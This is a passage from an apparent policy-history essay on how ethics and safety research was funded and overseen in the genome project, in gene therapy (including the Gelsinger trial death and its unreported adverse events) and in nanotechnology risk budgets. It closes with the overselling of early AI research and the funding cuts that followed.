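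The clearest influence on policy concerned insurance. A task force set up by the programme's advisers sent recommendations on genetic information to the White House group planning health reform in 1992 and 1993. The reform bill failed, but a narrower law in 1996 stopped health insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as an existing illness, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act followed in 2008. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to both laws. They also credit it with better consent forms for genetic studies and with some of the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics, which had patented human genes.

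These claims are plausible, but they show only that ELSI research was one influence on each decision. Congress might have acted without it. The authors include staff of a centre that the programme has funded since 2019, although they criticise the programme at length.

### The dispute over who set the agenda

At first the programme had a working group of outside experts that advised on grants, ran task forces, developed policy options and took public positions. In early 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in February, accusing the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and its statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily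 replaced her, called a split of 95% for mapping genes and 5% for studying the consequences "particularly absurd" and asked why it should not be 50:50.

Collins and his counterpart at the Energy Department then appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. In December 1996 the committee concluded that the working group's mandate was too broad for any single body, and recommended a separate committee on genetics policy under the health secretary. The working group's remaining members resigned. The advisory bodies that replaced it mostly reviewed the grants and suggested priorities.

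Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins wanted to remove a group he could not control or the group's policy work simply moved elsewhere. The government did create an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, but they add that few of the bodies that took over the work were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

Some critics believed that the programme existed mainly to protect the genome project. People inside and outside it described the set-aside as an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson was willing to pay. Andrews recalled him saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", led by the former child star Shirley Temple Black. Andrews was by then in open conflict with NIH, and Watson may have been joking. Bioethicists worried more generally that scholars who depended on the project's money would hesitate to criticise it.

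Other critics made the opposite complaint, that ELSI researchers had to speculate about technologies that did not yet exist and so tended to exaggerate the harms. They called this "ethics hype", which is close to Vinsel's "criti-hype", and feared that it would turn the public against useful research.

Neither charge fully fits the record. The programme paid for work that helped people who wanted limits on the use of genetic data, which it would not have done if it were only a shield. But the genome centre's managers controlled the money and, after 1996, most of the agenda. The programme's own advisers told NIH in 2005 that a research fund inside the government was "statutorily not capable" of presenting policy recommendations effectively to Congress or the public.

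### Gene therapy before it worked

In gene therapy, doctors usually deliver the new gene with a vector, most often a disabled virus that can enter the patient's cells but not spread. NIH scientists treated the first patients in 1990. Gene therapy was attractive because a single treatment might cure an inherited disease.

Businesses soon took an interest in gene therapy. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in the mid-1990s included a girl whom NIH doctors had treated, an investment banker and the president of a gene therapy company. The hearing covered the field's importance to the competitiveness of American biotechnology and a plan to consolidate the government's review of trials.

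By June 1995, NIH's review committee had approved 106 gene therapy trials, and 597 people had received transferred genes. NIH was spending about $200 million a year on related research, and industry was probably spending more. Harold Varmus, the NIH director, asked a panel co-chaired by Orkin and Motulsky to judge whether the investment was sound. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (1995) found that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. The new genes reached too few cells, many studies lacked proper controls, and only a minority could produce useful basic information.

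The panel blamed "overselling" by researchers and their sponsors for the widespread belief that gene therapy was more advanced than it was. It warned that companies were using premature trials and uncritical reports of results to attract investment. It also urged the heads of NIH's institutes to resist pressure to "round out" their programmes with gene therapy. False hopes could harm patients directly. For example, people with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs if they thought a cure was close.

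The panel found that in the rush to start trials, researchers had neglected basic work on how diseases develop. They also understood too little about how the body reacts to vectors, and in the cystic fibrosis trials they had underestimated the immune response to vectors made from adenovirus, a common cause of colds. This neglect of basic research was a form of crowding out, although the field as a whole had plenty of money. The panel recommended more basic research but no special increase in funding, since it saw no sign that a shortage of money was holding back clinical work.

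BioCentury's *Gene therapy wins faint praise* (1995) summarised the NIH panel's verdict for the industry as "over-hyped". Company researchers objected to the tone of the panel's report, according to Kathryn Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*.

### The review committee loses its power of approval

NIH had created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in the mid-1970s, after scientists paused their own gene-splicing experiments because they feared the consequences. From 1990 the committee reviewed every gene therapy trial at institutions that received NIH money for such research. It met in public and advised the NIH director whether to approve each trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to authorise each trial, but by law it had to keep most of what companies submitted confidential.

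NIH reduced the committee's role in stages, starting before Orkin and Motulsky reported. In April 1995 it exempted trials that closely resembled earlier ones from the committee's review. That September a panel under the biologist Inder Verma recommended ending case-by-case review to avoid what NIH's *Executive Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1995) calls "duplication of effort and unnecessary delay". The panel still wanted the committee to review trials that departed from familiar practice. In July 1996 Varmus proposed to go further, and in October 1997 the committee lost its power to approve even those unfamiliar trials. It could still discuss them in public, and it began holding conferences on broader questions, such as whether doctors should use gene transfer to enhance healthy people.

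The argument about duplication was reasonable, because two agencies were examining the same trials and only the FDA had legal authority to stop one. The early fears about gene-splicing had also mostly proved unfounded. Enthusiasm for the field probably played some part too, since Varmus had asked Verma's panel how the committee could "facilitate productive gene therapy research". But nothing on record is as direct as Commissioner Vance's 1956 remark that waiting for proof of safety might delay the breeder reactor. The Orkin-Motulsky panel did not formally assess the committee, though it saw a need for continued safety review by experts.

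### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, an enzyme that helps the liver remove ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs generally kept his condition under control. In 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania to find a safe dose of a modified adenovirus carrying the gene for the enzyme. The researchers did not expect any participant to benefit.

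Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes how the trial won approval. The researchers first planned to treat dying newborns but switched to adults with mild disease, partly because adults could consent for themselves. Arthur Caplan, a prominent bioethicist in the lead scientist's department, advocated this approach. The NIH committee debated the plan at length in December 1995, the month of the Orkin-Motulsky report. Some members objected to giving a risky treatment to fairly healthy people, and to infusing so much virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to use a vein elsewhere in the body, and the committee approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. In 1997 the FDA asked the researchers to return to infusing the liver directly, which it considered safer, but nobody told the committee about the change.

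On 13 September 1999, Gelsinger received the highest dose in the trial. His immune system reacted severely to the vector, his organs failed, and he died four days later. It was the first death that investigators attributed directly to gene transfer.

FDA inspectors found that Gelsinger's liver had not been working well enough that day for him to qualify for the trial. Earlier participants had shown liver damage serious enough that the trial's rules required a halt, and the researchers had not promptly told the FDA. Monkeys had died after receiving a similar vector at about 15 times his dose relative to body weight, but the consent form did not mention these deaths.

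The lead scientist, James Wilson, had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. By 1999 it was giving his institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of the company, and the university held 3.2%. A university committee had examined the arrangement in 1995. A draft of its minutes included a question, missing from the final version, about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability "if a patient died". The committee let Wilson keep his shares but took away their voting rights. The consent form disclosed the financial interests in one sentence, without amounts.

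Wilson said that money had not influenced any clinical decision. The university said that he had helped to design the trial and analyse its results, but had not recruited or treated patients. There is no direct evidence that he or his colleagues ignored a warning for the sake of Genovo. But the people who would have had to halt the trial worked in an institute that got a substantial part of its budget from the company.

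Promises about gene therapy also affected what the family understood. Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, defended the researchers for weeks after the death. "I believed this was working," he later wrote. At a public meeting of the NIH committee in December 1999, he learned that gene therapy had not been shown to work in people, a finding Orkin and Motulsky had published four years earlier.

The review committee could still approve or reject novel trials when it considered this one, so its later loss of that power does not explain why the trial was approved. The loss may have mattered afterwards, when the researchers changed the trial plan and had little reason to consult the committee again.

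### The missing reports

After the death, NIH asked everyone using similar vectors for their safety data. Researchers sent in records of 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen, according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*, a digest of newspaper reports from February 2000. Researchers had reported only 39, just under 6%, as the rules required. The Cancer Letter's *Republican Contenders Slam FDA Decision In Care Of Boy* (2000) quotes Senator Bill Frist citing the same figure of 652 and calling it "inexcusable". In March NIH raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *Human Trials*, so the 6% is approximate.

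The numbers measure failures to report, not how dangerous the treatment was. Serious adverse events included any death or hospital admission during a trial, whatever the cause, and many participants were dying of cancer. NIH said it had found no evidence linking the unreported deaths to gene therapy. The FDA may have received some of the missing reports under its own, narrower rules.

Some researchers said they had thought the duty to report ended when the committee lost its approval power. Amy Patterson, speaking for NIH, told the Senate that the duty had never depended on that power (*Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*, 2000). Other researchers admitted that disclosing deaths could shake investors' confidence in a company. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) mentions one investigator who asked NIH to keep a death confidential.

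LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told the senators that researchers no longer took the committee seriously. A working group that Varmus had appointed reached a similar view in NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). It judged it likely that the committee's loss of approval power had suggested to researchers that its advice was unimportant. These are informed opinions, and nobody compared reporting rates before and after 1997. The missing reports weaken the earlier case for relaxing the review, which relied on the trials' apparently good safety record. But some of the unreported events happened after 1995, so it is unclear how different the record would have looked when NIH made its first cuts.

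### Money for ethics, less power over trials

By the end of fiscal 1999, thirteen days after Gelsinger died, NIH had spent $58 million on the genome project's ethics programme. During the same years, it had taken away its review committee's power to approve trials. The FDA could still stop a trial, but it was short of staff. Its officials told the Senate that they had missed the violations in Pennsylvania because they relied on researchers' written reports instead of inspecting sites, California Healthline reported.

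The 1993 law tied the 5% to proposals about the genome project, and the FDA had a separate budget, so the ethics programme did not take this money from the inspectors. The money paid for studies and for training scholars, whereas protecting Gelsinger would have required someone to check the laboratory results of earlier participants and stop the trial. Walters had relevant expertise, and until January 2000, a month before he testified, he chaired the group that advised on the ethics programme's grants. That role let him advise on research about genetics but gave him no authority over a gene therapy trial.

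A set-aside can therefore grow while oversight gets weaker. NIH's spending on ethics and safety rose steadily in the 1990s, but the changes to the review committee cost almost nothing and did not appear in the budget.

### New rules, another setback and approved treatments

Staff and money for trial safety increased after the death. The FDA began to require a monitoring plan for each gene therapy trial, and both the FDA and NIH promised more inspections. In 2000 the health department set up a more senior office to protect research participants, and in 2004 the FDA and NIH opened a public database of gene transfer trials. Varmus's working group recommended that no patient join a trial before the NIH committee had finished reviewing it, but did not ask for the committee's power to approve trials to be restored.

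The FDA shut down all of the Pennsylvania institute's clinical trials in January 2000, and the institute closed in 2002. The university increased the staff of the office that supports its ethics review boards from 5 to 23 between 1998 and 2005. In 2005 it paid $517,496 to settle the government's claims. Wilson accepted limits on his clinical research until 2010, and none of the parties admitted fault.

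Investors also lost money, but the death may not have been the main reason. Another biotechnology company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, in a deal that gave Wilson shares then worth about $13.5 million. The shares later plummeted, as did those of many technology companies in those years.

The next setback came from two trials, in Paris and London, that had helped their patients, 20 children born without a working immune system. *Raising Gene Therapy for Unmet Medical Needs in Japan* reports that the gene transfer itself caused leukaemia in five of them. In January 2003, the FDA halted American trials that used the same kind of vector in blood stem cells. It eased the ban that April.

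Research continued through both episodes. Researchers had registered 372 trials with NIH by early 2000, and a later worldwide count reached 2,597. The two counts cover different areas, so they don't show whether work slowed in between. *Small populations, big impact*, a 2026 review, argues that reactions to news of such harms were sometimes disproportionate and delayed treatments for patients with few alternatives. It also says Gelsinger's death prompted more work on safer vectors and immune responses, which the 1995 panel had asked for.

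The case for special review weakened again as experience with gene therapy grew. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that the NIH committee stop reviewing most gene therapy trials and focus on new vectors and unusual risks (Check Hayden, 2013, *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review*).

In 1995, Orkin and Motulsky warned that bone marrow and organ transplants had taken more than two decades of frequent failure to become accepted treatments. The FDA approved Luxturna, a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, in 2017, 27 years after NIH treated its first gene therapy patients. It approved Zolgensma, for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, in 2019. Both therapies use a different virus from the one that killed Gelsinger.

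## Nanotechnology: imagined dangers, real particles and disputed safety budgets

Nanotechnology's most famous danger, unlike the harm to patients in early gene therapy, is still hypothetical. Both that danger and the field's grandest promise came from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. He expected them to make almost anything cheaply from common materials and to repair diseased cells from the inside.

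Assemblers would be cheap because they could build more assemblers, but the same ability made them dangerous. In Drexler's example, a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine has become almost 69 billion. Within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first. The grey goo fear came from this runaway copying. Drexler opposed banning the research because he thought less careful people would then do it. He wanted researchers to design safeguards in advance.

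In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that small groups might one day make machines or organisms that copy themselves, without the rare materials and large installations that nuclear weapons require. He proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. His role in building the computer industry made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

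Joy's essay appeared at an awkward time for the US government, while Congress was considering President Clinton's budget request for fiscal 2001. Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in that request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The NNI coordinates the nanotechnology research of many federal agencies.

### Were the initiative's leaders protecting its funding?

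The chemist Richard Smalley became the best-known critic of assemblers. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, football-shaped molecules made of 60 carbon atoms, and had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control it. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for them all. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them.

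Drexler replied that enzymes build molecules without fingers, and that his machines would hold reactive molecules in position instead of picking up single atoms. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. Their exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, ended with Smalley accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

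In an essay the next year, Drexler claimed that the leaders of nanotechnology funding had turned against his vision partly because they feared public concern about its dangers would interfere with research money. There is some evidence for this. In a National Science Foundation report on the technology's social implications, Smalley had urged readers not to let the nightmare of nanobots scare them away and said the initiative should go forward.

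The initiative's leaders also continued to make many of the large promises. Its plan from 2000 mentioned materials ten times stronger than steel and much lighter, and ways to detect tumours of only a few cells. Mihail Roco, who chaired the committee that oversaw the initiative, published a timeline in 2004 in which "guided molecular assembly" and "evolutionary systems" would arrive in later decades. The idea the leaders rejected most firmly was the self-copying machine.

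However, someone who sincerely thought nanobots were impossible would have defended the budget in the same way. Smalley's objections were about chemistry, and many chemists shared them. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he privately believed in the danger while denying it in public. Concern for funding probably made the rejection louder, but it does not seem to have been the main reason for it. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would be able to do, a position less dismissive than Smalley's and much more cautious than Drexler's. Drexler himself argued in 2004, with Chris Phoenix, that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living machines that copy themselves.

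### The 2003 research act

In December 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave the initiative a legal basis. The act called for research on ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, and for public discussion through means such as citizens' panels. It also ordered a study of responsible development, to cover self-replicating machines (the basis of the "grey goo" scenario), their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence.

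Unlike the 1993 law on the genome project, the act did not reserve a share of the budget for these questions. The initiative also had no money of its own to redirect. *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, explains that each agency chose and paid for its own projects. A working group on environmental and health implications met frequently and helped agencies cooperate, but it could not tell them what to study or make them spend enough.

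The arrangement also made one body responsible for both promoting nanotechnology and coordinating research into its risks. Environmental Defense (2007), a campaign group, asked Congress for a "clearer and stronger separation" between officials who develop the technology and those who examine its risks. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted a similar separation. The conflict of interest was milder in nanotechnology because the initiative did not license anything, and regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were separate.

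### From nanobots to nanoparticles

While the argument about nanobots continued, companies were putting very small particles of ordinary substances into sunscreens, clothes, food packaging and sports equipment. These particles could not copy themselves, but people could breathe them in, swallow them or rub them on their skin. In *Nanotechnology* (2006), Andrew Maynard reviewed what scientists knew about the risks. Maynard, a physicist who had studied workplace safety for the government, was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a policy group in Washington.

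Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, had caused inflammation and scar-like lumps in the lungs of animals. In another experiment, rats exposed to nanoparticles died within 30 minutes, although researchers would have considered the same amount a safe daily dose in a more conventional form. Nobody planned to sell that material, and the researchers had not set out to study nanotechnology. Maynard knew of no well-documented case of an engineered nanomaterial making a person ill, but he added that nobody had been looking properly.

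Safety rules based on weight may not work well for nanomaterials. A powder with particles 20 nanometres across has 100 times the surface area of the same weight of powder with particles 2 micrometres across, and a million times as many particles. British scientific academies had estimated that the world would make 58,000 tonnes of engineered nanomaterials a year between 2011 and 2020. Maynard calculated that, if harm depends on surface area or the number of particles, this could be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion tonnes of conventional material. The range is so wide because little was known about which property mattered.

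The existing research matched the market poorly. Among six common types of nanomaterial, carbon-based ones received $6.3 million in funding for risk research, about four times as much as the other five combined, but appeared in only 34% of the consumer products that Maynard's group had listed. Silver appeared in 30%. Researchers had 24 projects on the lungs and none on the gut, even though companies were selling nanomaterials for people to eat.

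The word "nano" could also cause trouble by itself. In 2006 a German company recalled Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and tiles, after users had breathing problems and some went to hospital. The manufacturer had used the promise of nanotechnology to sell the spray, and the press then blamed nanotechnology for the harm. It later appeared that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

### Five totals for one year

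The government first estimated that agencies spent about $100 million a year on research related to the risks of nanotechnology. Critics said this included work with no obvious bearing on risk, and in 2005 the NNI used stricter criteria and reduced the estimate to $38.5 million. *Nanotechnology research*, in the trade newsletter The Rose Sheet, reported that the White House science office put the figure for fiscal 2006 at $37.5 million. The figure later settled at $37.7 million. It included only projects whose primary purpose was to understand and address the technology's risks.

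In early 2008, the NNI published a strategy for risk research that listed 246 projects and put spending for the same year at $68 million. The higher figure probably reflects a looser definition of risk research. The list included studies of drug delivery and medical imaging. These can produce useful information about toxicity, but their main purpose is treatment or diagnosis, and agencies had normally left such work out of the $37.7 million.

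Maynard went through the list project by project and gave his results to a House committee that April. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard sorted the projects into four groups according to their published summaries:

- A highly relevant project focused explicitly on risks to health, safety or the environment. A study of how toxic a particular nanomaterial is would qualify.
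- A substantially relevant project had another main aim but contributed directly to understanding risk. An example is an instrument that both developers and safety researchers could use to measure nanomaterials.
- A project had some relevance if it might also generate useful data about hazards, as research on a new treatment might.
- A marginally relevant project was basic or applied research with only a slight connection to risk, such as a new microscope technique that someone might try out on a hazardous material.

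Maynard rated only 62 of the 246 projects as highly relevant to safety, and they cost an estimated $12.8 million. He agreed that every project had some connection to safety and that the NNI was right to list them all, but he called the $68 million total "highly misleading". He rated the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which received more than $28 million a year, as marginal. The official strategy gave no amounts for individual projects, so readers could not tell how much of the laboratory's funding was included in the $68 million.

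A month earlier, GAO's auditors had checked the smaller official figure by examining 119 projects at the five agencies responsible for nearly all the spending. They concluded that 22 projects, worth $6.5 million, were not mainly about risk. Many of these used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Building a better water filter, for example, may well protect health without showing whether nanoparticles are dangerous.

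| Who counted | What they included | $ million, fiscal 2006 | Share of all NNI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI risk strategy | All 246 listed projects | 68 | 5.0% |
| NNI budget report | Projects reported as mainly about risk | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| GAO | The same, after removing 22 projects (five agencies) | 30.5 | 2.3% |
| Maynard | Listed projects of high or substantial relevance | 28.9 | 2.1% |
| Maynard | Listed projects of high relevance | 12.8 | 0.9% |

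The lowest figure has weaknesses too. Maynard's list gives no amount for 16 of the highly relevant projects, so the total is only approximate. One of the largest items in it is a $948,159 programme on asthma near the Mexican border, which a sceptic might have placed in a lower group. *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short*, a February 2008 statement from Maynard's own organisation, put the highly relevant share of projects at 40%, but in April he reported 25%. He also found relevant projects that the NNI had missed, which raised his strict total to $20.4 million, still less than a third of $68 million.

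This is a clear example of relabelling, but the auditors did not find that anyone intended to deceive. Until 2004, agencies could report research on cleaning up pollution as a separate category. The NNI then adopted new categories, none of which covered such projects. Managers at the National Science Foundation, which funded 20 of the 22 misplaced projects, put them under safety because nothing else fitted better. Nobody had told agencies how to divide a project that belonged in two categories, and budget officials checked only the totals.

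### The request for a tenth of the budget

Maynard asked Congress to reserve at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research money, about $150 million a year, for work on health, safety and the environment. At least $50 million of that would pay for answers that regulators and companies needed urgently, and the rest would fund more exploratory research. He also wanted a coordinator with authority over the funding and a public database showing the cost and relevance of every project.

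Which projects counted as safety research mattered as much as the percentage set aside for it. Ten per cent of the 2006 budget would have been about $135 million. Under the definition that produced the $68 million figure, agencies were already halfway to that target and could have moved closer by listing more medical research. Under Maynard's strictest definition, they would have had to increase their spending tenfold.

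Floyd Kvamme, a venture capitalist who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, which reviewed the initiative, gave the official reply. Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health safety impacts of nanotechnology* quotes him calling a fixed percentage "arbitrary", "overly prescriptive" and "problematic in both practice and principle". His objection was reasonable, because the cost of testing whether silver particles harm fish does not depend on how much the government spends on computer chips. Safety funding set as a fixed share would also fall whenever the total budget fell, even if more people were using the products. But Maynard had based the $50 million on a list of specific research needs, so the objection applied only to the rest of his request.

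Clayton Teague, who directed the NNI's coordination office, had defended the initiative's record two years earlier in Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006). He said that risk research had "grown steadily" since 2001 and that it would be hard to set up a single agency in charge of it all. He nevertheless called Maynard's report thoughtful.

The draft bill before the House committee in 2008 contained the 10% minimum. Neither that bill nor any other bill introduced up to 2014 to renew the 2003 act became law.

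### The share after 2006

Official safety spending nevertheless rose from $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or about 5% of the initiative's budget, according to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012). The auditors again reviewed individual projects and found that 43 of 236, worth $15.5 million, were not clearly about risk. The government had issued no new written guidance since their first audit, and the National Science Foundation was still reporting projects with only some relevance.

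Most of the increase was nevertheless real. The auditors questioned about 18% of projects in each year, so mislabelling cannot explain why the total more than doubled. Without the doubtful projects, spending rose from $30.5 million to $76 million, although the second audit covered two more agencies. Inflation accounts for a small part of the rise.

The initiative's total budget peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion in 2015. Safety research held up better than the rest. In budget documents for fiscal 2016, dedicated safety research made up 7% of the total and related work about another 3%. Together these reached the 10% Maynard had requested, but only by including the kind of loosely related research he had wanted to keep separate.

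Safety then lost ground even as the total recovered. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) reports spending on "responsible development", the closest current category. The initiative has reorganised its categories since the earlier years, so the comparison is rough:

| Fiscal year | Safety or responsible development ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
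|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 1,351 | 2.8% |
| 2010 | 90 | 1,900 | about 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

The 2026 figures are the administration's request, and Congress decides what agencies receive. The request would cut funding for the whole initiative by about a third and for responsible development by more than two-thirds. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers to workers, would contribute nothing, down from $8 million. The National Science Foundation's contribution would fall from $13.5 million to $3.2 million. Funding for the military's nanotechnology research would rise from $360.7 million to $394.2 million.

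Some of the decline since 2016 may be reasonable, because scientists do not need to keep repeating basic toxicity studies of familiar materials. Some safety work also appears under other budget headings. The Food and Drug Administration's nanotechnology spending has increased to between $11 million and $12 million a year as companies submit more medical products for review, and most of that spending falls outside the responsible development category. But neither point explains ending NIOSH's programme while new materials are still reaching workplaces.

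The promise has also changed, with the 2026 document presenting nanotechnology mainly as a foundation for other priorities, including artificial intelligence, quantum computing and defence. This framing may help to protect the laboratories, since the request still includes $211.8 million for research facilities, down from $250.4 million the year before. It does much less for safety research, which depends on concern about the hazards of the materials themselves.

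### What the money bought

By 2010 the government's safety researchers were most often studying carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide, a mix closer to what companies were selling than the carbon-heavy research of 2005. The Food and Drug Administration investigated whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen could pass through the skin. NIOSH studied how nanotubes affect the lungs and whether nanoparticles get through respirator filters. In 2013 it recommended that the air workers breathe contain no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre, averaged over a working day. The limit was not binding, but before this research employers had little to base one on.

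The harm the spending prevented is harder to estimate. In 2012 GAO's auditors noted that little was still known about how many workers were exposed or how the exposure affected them. The official research strategy had no targets or deadlines for measuring progress and did not adequately estimate what the necessary research would cost.

### Did grey goo help or hurt?

Joy's warning may have helped make the social consequences of nanotechnology a respectable subject for Congress. The 2003 act probably mentions self-replicating machines because of the public argument about them. Once agencies had a duty to consider the technology's harms, toxicologists could cite that duty when asking for money.

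The fear of grey goo could also make real hazards harder to discuss. In 2006 Maynard still felt he had to assure readers that he was not lending credence to the "science-fiction fantasy" of nanobots taking over the world. He complained that some people dismissed any concern about nanotechnology as the musings of "Luddites". Toxicologists may have lost time and goodwill as a result, but there is no good evidence that they lost funding.

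The timing suggests that concern about real particles did more to increase the safety budget than fear of imagined machines. Agencies began to report safety research separately only in fiscal 2005, five years after Joy's essay, and GAO attributes the change to growing concern about health and environmental risks. By then, animal experiments had given people specific reasons to worry. The large increase came between 2006 and 2010, when Maynard and the auditors were publicly questioning the official totals. Toxicologists could test whether nanotubes damaged lungs and give agencies results to act on, but nobody could run a comparable experiment on grey goo.

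An Intel director called Maynard's 2006 report "an important contribution", and business groups also asked for more federal money for safety research because they feared lawsuits and a public backlash if a product went wrong. The Magic Nano recall that spring had shown them how quickly a backlash could start, even against a product that contained no nanoparticles.

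## AI's earlier booms and funding cuts, and what they did to warnings

For most of AI's history, the danger that people might lose control of an intelligent machine was as hard to test as nanotechnology's "grey goo" scenario. Mathematicians raised this danger as early as 1951, but almost nobody funded research on it for about sixty years. Meanwhile, AI researchers repeatedly won funding with forecasts that came true decades late or not at all, and then lost much of that funding. Researchers may have learned from those failures to distrust every dramatic claim about AI, including warnings about its dangers.

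### Forecasts and military money

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how they told a scientific society with close military ties that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was not scientific writing. Simon and Newell replied that they were alerting the country's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away.

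The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958, became the field's main funder. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without formal competition or a commitment to particular results. Haigh explains that AI had no obvious commercial products and needed expensive computers, so the field's health depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

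The forecasts grew bolder. In 1960 Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in every function in an organisation. When Burck reported on the field for *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), Simon still stood by his forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, though only three years were left. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

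### ALPAC, Lighthill and the cuts

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 the ALPAC panel, sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding stopped abruptly, and Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes a historian as saying that the work came to "a virtual end" for over a decade.

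In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI that it had commissioned from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. Historians often blame him for the collapse of British AI funding. Haigh adds that the council wanted the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's leading AI centre, so the report may have been as much a pretext for the cut as a cause.

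ARPA also reduced its support in the early 1970s. The AI researcher Hans Moravec, quoted by Garvey, recalled that scientists who had delivered much less than they promised felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". ARPA then cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. This resembles Brown's account of xenotransplantation, whose advocates spoke more confidently as doubts grew.

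Congress also contributed to the funding cuts. Worried about military influence over universities, it limited the agency to research with direct military relevance, in 1969 according to Popular Science or 1973 according to Haigh. AI laboratories would therefore have lost some money even if their forecasts had been modest.

### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

The next boom relied on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. One of the best known, XCON, turned orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing specifications. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

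Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led this work, also knew how to raise public money. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million computing research programme. Feigenbaum praised it at its launch in Tokyo, then toured American universities warning that it threatened the United States. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, he called a large American response "essential to the national defense". The US military soon began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme of about $1 billion. Britain's Alvey programme received $500 million, and Europe's ESPRIT programme received $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey points out that the Japanese project included no plans for commercial products.

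At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "worst case scenario" in which the projects failed, companies lost interest and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some colleagues were already calling this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. In a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh writes that events by the end of the decade matched McDermott's description. The military abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own.

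### How many winters, and how cold?

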